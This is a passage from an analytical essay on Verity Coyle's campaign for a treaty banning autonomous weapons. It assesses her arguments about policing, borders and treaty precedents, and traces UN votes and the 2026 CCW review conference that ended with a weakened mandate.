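Coyle expected police to acquire autonomous weapons because they had adopted military weapons before. She told the Lords that "everything that starts in the military eventually ends up in police forces", and gave tear gas and kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets, as examples. Her claim is false as a general rule, since no police force has ballistic missiles.

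Tear gas fits the claim fairly well. Armies used it in the First World War, and many police forces adopted it afterwards. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited it as a method of warfare but let police continue to use it. That exception is a good reason not to draft a treaty on autonomous weapons for war alone.

Rubber bullets fit less well, because they were never really battlefield weapons. The British Army introduced them in Northern Ireland in 1970 to control riots. Coyle also said that forces now use both weapons in ways nobody designed them for, and that in many cases this amounts to torture or other ill-treatment. Rubber bullets fit this narrower claim better, because soldiers were supposed to bounce them off the ground, and a direct shot to the head can kill.

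Amnesty was worried about police robots long before Coyle's evidence. In *Stopping the killer robots before it's too late* (2014), it asked readers to picture robotic vehicles tracking protesters and firing bullets and tear gas at them. In 2018 Rasha Abdul Rahim told Computer Weekly that Israel had recently used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza. Because the drones were semi-autonomous, a person may still have chosen the targets.

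The CCW is badly suited to this problem because it is a law-of-war treaty. Its scope clause, as amended in 2001, expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A protocol on autonomous weapons would probably have the same limit. Some states have raised human rights law in Geneva, but the discussions have concentrated on armed conflict. Coyle complained to the Lords that the CCW was "restricting this debate to military use".

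Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to apply in all circumstances and to include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", a phrase that covers police as well as soldiers. This broad scope is one reason campaigners want to move the discussion to the UN General Assembly.

### Border control

Coyle has said less about borders than her organisations have. In 2022 she said that security forces increasingly use new digital technologies developed for the use of force, and the settings she listed included border security, immigration enforcement, private security and counterterrorism. She did not elaborate on borders, and she did not mention them to the Lords in 2023.

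Amnesty's other texts go further on border control. Amnesty International UK and Stop Killer Robots warned in 2021 that recognition technologies could be disastrous there. Amnesty International's *Open letter to the Rapporteurs on the EU AI Act* (2023), published in the same month as Coyle's Lords evidence, is about surveillance rather than weapons. It called for a ban on AI emotion recognition in migration and border control, citing the great imbalance of power between the authorities and people on the move, and the risks to privacy, liberty, non-discrimination and fair trial.

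*A Hazard to Human Rights* has little about borders, but its account of policing applies there. Outside armed conflict, a border guard may use lethal force only to protect life, and a person crossing a border does not usually threaten anyone's life. A gun that fired at whoever crossed would therefore break this rule even if it detected people perfectly. Human Rights Watch also warns that a weapon might give spoken commands before it fires, which a deaf person could not obey. Many people at a border could not obey them either, because they don't speak the language.

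Existing border systems mostly do only the surveillance part of what Coyle's swarm would do. UK Border Force has piloted live facial recognition on the ferry route between Dublin and Holyhead, according to INCLO. Human Rights Watch mentions Roborder, a European Union project to patrol borders with swarms of drones. The project's official title describes it as a surveillance project. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, though arming a swarm like Roborder's would bring it close to Coyle's example.

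### Would precise machines spare civilians?

At the 2022 parliamentary meeting, Daniel Clarke argued for precision weapons by comparing them with the thousands of British bombers that struck cities almost indiscriminately in the Second World War. He said modern missiles with autonomous terminal guidance do far more with much less potential for indiscriminate damage. If machines can kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

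Clarke's example does not quite address Coyle's proposal. Terminal guidance helps a missile hit a target that someone has already chosen, whereas Coyle objects to weapons that choose targets themselves. Even an accurate missile can kill a family if its target is the wrong building.

Sidharth Kaushal, the defence analyst at that meeting, said that an enemy with good electronic warfare can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which creates a strong military incentive to build drones that work without that link. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy has real value where communications fail or commanders must decide quickly. But it argues that current AI is most dangerous in those same conditions, and that operators are then most inclined to trust the machine. This argument supports caution with today's systems, and would weaken if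 they became more robust.

Human soldiers and police are biased too, and some commit atrocities. Docherty concedes this, but said in the statement from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that "it would be worse to replace them with machines", because people can uphold rights and understand the consequences of their actions. This argument doesn't settle whether people or machines would do more harm. Engineers can test a machine for bias thousands of times before deployment, which nobody can do with a police officer. But a fault that testing misses may affect every copy.

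Coyle has not really engaged with this comparison. When Lord Sarfraz asked whether she could see a way for autonomous weapons to make the world safer, she answered "No" and went on to talk about the treaty and Phalanx. She did not address whether some of these weapons might spare civilians. If a weapon did, most of her case against using it in war would rest on dignity and accountability.

### "Maximum lethality"

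Coyle's criticism of the United States sharpened in 2026, after she had joined Human Rights Watch. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected limits set by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Coyle and her colleague Anna Bacciarelli responded on 3 March in Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), calling the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. They added that a January memo had apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also repeated the arguments about accountability and bias, and warned that fully autonomous weapons would struggle in places like protests.

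Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has called for "maximum lethality" and complained about "stupid rules of engagement". After he told Congress that the military would soon have a command for autonomous warfare, Coyle said that a sole focus on maximum lethality was "inherently incompatible with civilian protection" (Common Dreams, *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*).

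The word "sole" matters because an army can try to be more lethal to its enemy and still take care to spare civilians. Coyle asked for safeguards that would make US forces take that care, based on the IHL rules of distinction and proportionality. She also said that the lack of serious guardrails put civilians at risk both in the United States and abroad, and that the concern some members of Congress and state legislators had expressed was not enough.

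## Can a treaty work if the major military powers resist it?

Coyle does not expect every state to join the treaty or obey it. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, citing allegations of tens of thousands of war crimes in Ukraine, asked whether international regulation could be effective. Coyle told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that "no international norm is universally complied with". Norms still set a benchmark, she said, and can stigmatise states that ignore it. Over time, only "a handful of wrong actors" would use the worst systems. A treaty could also set up monitoring and information sharing to help curb unlawful development and transfers.

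Stigma can put pressure even on a state that never joins the treaty. Its allies may refuse to let it store the weapon on their territory, its manufacturers may lose foreign customers, and its ministers have to defend each use in public. But this pressure depends on others being able to tell that the state used the weapon.

Coyle cited the treaties on chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. The chemical weapons treaty is a poor test of her theory, because the United States, Russia and China all joined the 1993 convention, which also has its own inspectors. None of those countries joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.

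### Landmines and cluster munitions

Both treaties came about because the CCW failed to ban the weapons. In May 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to come back and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and they did. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to negotiate a ban. Talks began in February 2007 and produced a treaty text in May 2008.

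More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and together they destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between the late 1990s and 2013, though they rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine. The United States stayed out but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Stigma seems to have discouraged their use, but the US had already stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign against mines may deserve more of the credit than the treaty does.

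The treaty held up badly once its members felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. Ukraine, also a member, said it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow in wartime. The United States had agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine mines. Russia never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and the five governments said they could not give up a weapon that Russia kept. Coyle's critics in the Lords predicted something similar for autonomous weapons.

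The cluster-munition treaty has about 110 parties. Monitors have found no use of the weapons by a state that had joined, and the last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. But in July 2023, less than three months after Coyle gave evidence, the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. President Biden called it a very difficult decision, and Britain, which is a party to the treaty, publicly distanced itself from the transfer. Stigma made the transfer embarrassing but did not prevent it. Lithuania left this treaty too, in March 2025, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats of procurement and proliferation.

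Coyle is right that both treaties have "consolidated norms and driven positive change", but autonomous weapons are a harder case. Many generals in the 1990s thought they could do without landmines, whereas armies now see autonomy as increasingly valuable. Violations of a mine ban are also much easier to identify, because anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

Coyle answered Lord Lisvane's complaint that regulation was "glacially slow" by pointing to the Arms Trade Treaty, which she said she had worked on for nearly ten years. She said the United States, Russia and China had all taken part in the negotiations. "They may not have signed up and be adhering to the principles," she said, but the treaty was still stigmatising bad conduct.

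Coyle was right about Russia, which never signed. The United States did sign in September 2013 but never ratified, and in 2019 the Trump administration told the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party. Coyle was wrong about China, which abstained when the General Assembly adopted the treaty but acceded in 2020, before she spoke.

The mistake weakened her own case, since China's accession shows that a major power can join a treaty years after others have written the rules. It is more doubtful that membership changed what China exports. Chinese companies continued to supply Myanmar's military after its 2021 coup. Britain, which Coyle praised as a strong advocate of the treaty, kept licensing arms for Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. The ATT leaves each government to judge the risk of its own exports, so a state can join and still judge its customers leniently. A treaty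 on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if it let each member define "human control".

The ATT is a better precedent for procedure. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference, so the treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Coyle could have cited this when Lord Hamilton asked whether Russia's veto was final.

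### Rivals, sheds and slow diplomacy

Lord Sarfraz worried that if Britain overregulated its development of these weapons, adversaries would not "play ball" and Britain would fall behind. Taddeo replied that states that do not respect human rights should not set the standard, and that governments can create incentives to comply. Blanchard added that a car needs brakes to be driven well, and that he could see no military advantage in a weapon that cannot distinguish combatants from civilians.

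Blanchard's argument works for weapons that are already unlawful, but Coyle's treaty would also ban a machine that attacked only soldiers and did so accurately. Giving up such a machine could put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy did not do the same.

Lord Lisvane pointed out that plutonium production needs large industrial plants that inspectors can find, while someone could put together an autonomous weapon in "an anonymous shed in some suburb". Taddeo replied that people still lock their doors although burglars are hard to catch. She also doubted that anyone in a shed could build a weapon that could compete with a state's, and asked what the authorities could do with such a person if no law banned the work.

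Her reply deals reasonably well with criminals and small armed groups. It deals less well with a state that converts a lawful drone into a banned weapon through a software update, which leaves inspectors nothing to look for. Inspectors can visit a factory under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but monitoring autonomous weapons would probably depend on governments disclosing their testing and keeping records of attacks. The governments with the most to hide would be the least likely to cooperate. Lord Fairfax raised a related problem of proof. Taddeo thought investigators should at least be able to trace a bad outcome to a particular weapon, even if they could not explain why it had behaved that way.

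Lord Fairfax also asked whether a state under attack could use fully autonomous weapons in self-defence even if a treaty had outlawed them. Blanchard, who said he was not a lawyer, answered that in the ethics of war a just cause does not excuse unjust methods. The same principle applies in the law on how states fight. But the Baltic states' departure from the landmine treaty shows that a government can leave a treaty before having to decide whether to break it, if the treaty allows withdrawal.

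The precedents suggest that the forum explains much of the slowness. Canada and Norway each went from an invitation to a treaty text in less than a year and a half because they invited governments that already wanted a ban. The CCW has held talks for twelve years but has yet to start negotiating.

### From Geneva to New York

Coyle wanted to move treaty talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) well before she gave evidence to the Lords. The CCW's sixth review conference, in December 2021, ended without a negotiating mandate and told the Group of Governmental Experts only to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Coyle, then at Amnesty, called for an "external process".

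In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. Coyle told the Lords it showed "a growing head of steam" towards regulation, but it did not commit its signatories to a treaty, and she acknowledged that they held different positions. Latin American and Caribbean governments went further in February 2023, when they met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén communiqué, which called for a legally binding instrument. Coyle attended the meeting and said Britain had been invited but did not go.

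Coyle argued for moving the talks to New York partly because she thought everyone these weapons might affect should have a say. All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, and many of them are outside the CCW. The move would also avoid the CCW's consensus rule. When Lord Hamilton asked whether the world had to wait for Russia to lift its veto, Coyle said no, because Russia had blocked progress only "in that particular forum".

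The Assembly has since passed a resolution on the subject every year. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on each text before the full Assembly does.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
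| 2025 | An end to the Geneva discussions, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly passed the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The 2026 committee figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty.

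The majority has stayed about the same size while the resolutions have become more demanding. The opposition has changed more. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. On 29 October 2026, it joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting no.

The two-day New York consultations in May 2025 let states outside the CCW speak and gave more time to human rights than the Geneva talks had, but they had no mandate to negotiate. The 2026 resolution also sent the matter back to the CCW. Many governments that vote for negotiations evidently still want the military powers to take part, and a vote for this resolution doesn't commit anyone to negotiate without them. The treaty's supporters also lack a finished text to put to a vote, which the ATT's supporters had in 2013.

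### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal for the November 2026 conference. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

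Human Rights Watch had already called the GGE's September text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

Russia first objected to the observers at CCW meetings. It accused the European Union, which attends as an observer, of using its speaking time to "politicise" the discussion. Russia wanted observers to speak only in a slot at the end of the day, with a guarantee that the slot would end if any state complained about what they said. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that two smaller CCW meetings the week before ended without adopting their agendas because of this dispute. The United States and Britain opposed Russia's conditions. Britain said that moving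 observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add", which is consistent with Coyle's praise in 2023 for its support of civil society's access.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, so delegates negotiated informally behind closed doors. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc. By midweek, 98 states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, gave a similar figure of around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

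China's position is less clear. It did not vote against the October resolution, and since 2018 it has said that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its ban would apply only to weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off and can evolve by themselves. A treaty on those terms would cover almost nothing that anyone is building, and probably not the Kargu-2.

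Britain did not back an Irish-led statement on 22 October in which 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was also among the states resisting binding rules at the conference, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. The diplomats were anonymous and from other delegations, but their account is consistent with the British government's earlier view that existing law is enough.

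In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text became weaker. On Thursday evening delegates were discussing replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". By Friday afternoon the goal had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became simply a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.

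At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a group of experts to report back in 2028. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

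Any one of the treaty's supporters could have rejected this result under the consensus rule, and by Stop Killer Robots' own standard they should have. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report that does not quote Coyle. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

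The wording of the GGE's task has moved somewhat closer to a treaty. In 2021 the task was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But at that rate a treaty could take many more years, and Russia or the United States can still stop it in 2028.

### Coyle's forecasts, three years on

Coyle told the Lords in 2023 that some states had not had to reveal their reluctance because they were "shadowed" by Russia. Much of this turned out to be right, as the United States now openly votes against negotiations. But its vote changed after a change of government, so some of the opposition may be new. Because Russia objected to the word "negotiate" on the last night, no other government had to decide whether to block the mandate alone, and some may still be concealing their reluctance.

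Coyle was too optimistic about the United States. She had told Lord Hamilton that there was "a real willingness to work towards regulation" among the Chinese, American and NATO officials she had met, and that even the non-binding guidance the United States preferred was moving in the right direction. In 2026 the United States still preferred non-binding guidance, but was using it as an alternative to a treaty.

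Coyle's forecast about Britain has not yet come true. She said it was "just a matter of time" before Britain took the right side, and pointed to its change of mind over the ATT. But Britain changed its mind early in that case. It was one of the seven sponsors of the 2006 General Assembly resolution that began the UN process, only three years after the public campaign started. The ATT also added little to existing British export rules. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict weapons that British forces may want, and Coyle herself thought the government's ambition to lead in technology was one of the main obstacles.

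Her prediction of growing momentum was right in that more governments now want a treaty, but it is still unclear whether they would write one without the military powers. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modeled on the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Norway led one of those processes, and any of the 98 states could start another without Russia's permission.

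Such a treaty would at first bind mostly states that do not make these weapons. It might affect the states that do mainly through their customers. Turkey sells drones to many countries, and if enough of them had promised not to buy weapons that hunt people, its manufacturers would have a reason to leave that function out. The prospect of losing export sales would put much less pressure on the United States, Russia or China, whose own armed forces are large enough to keep a manufacturer in business.
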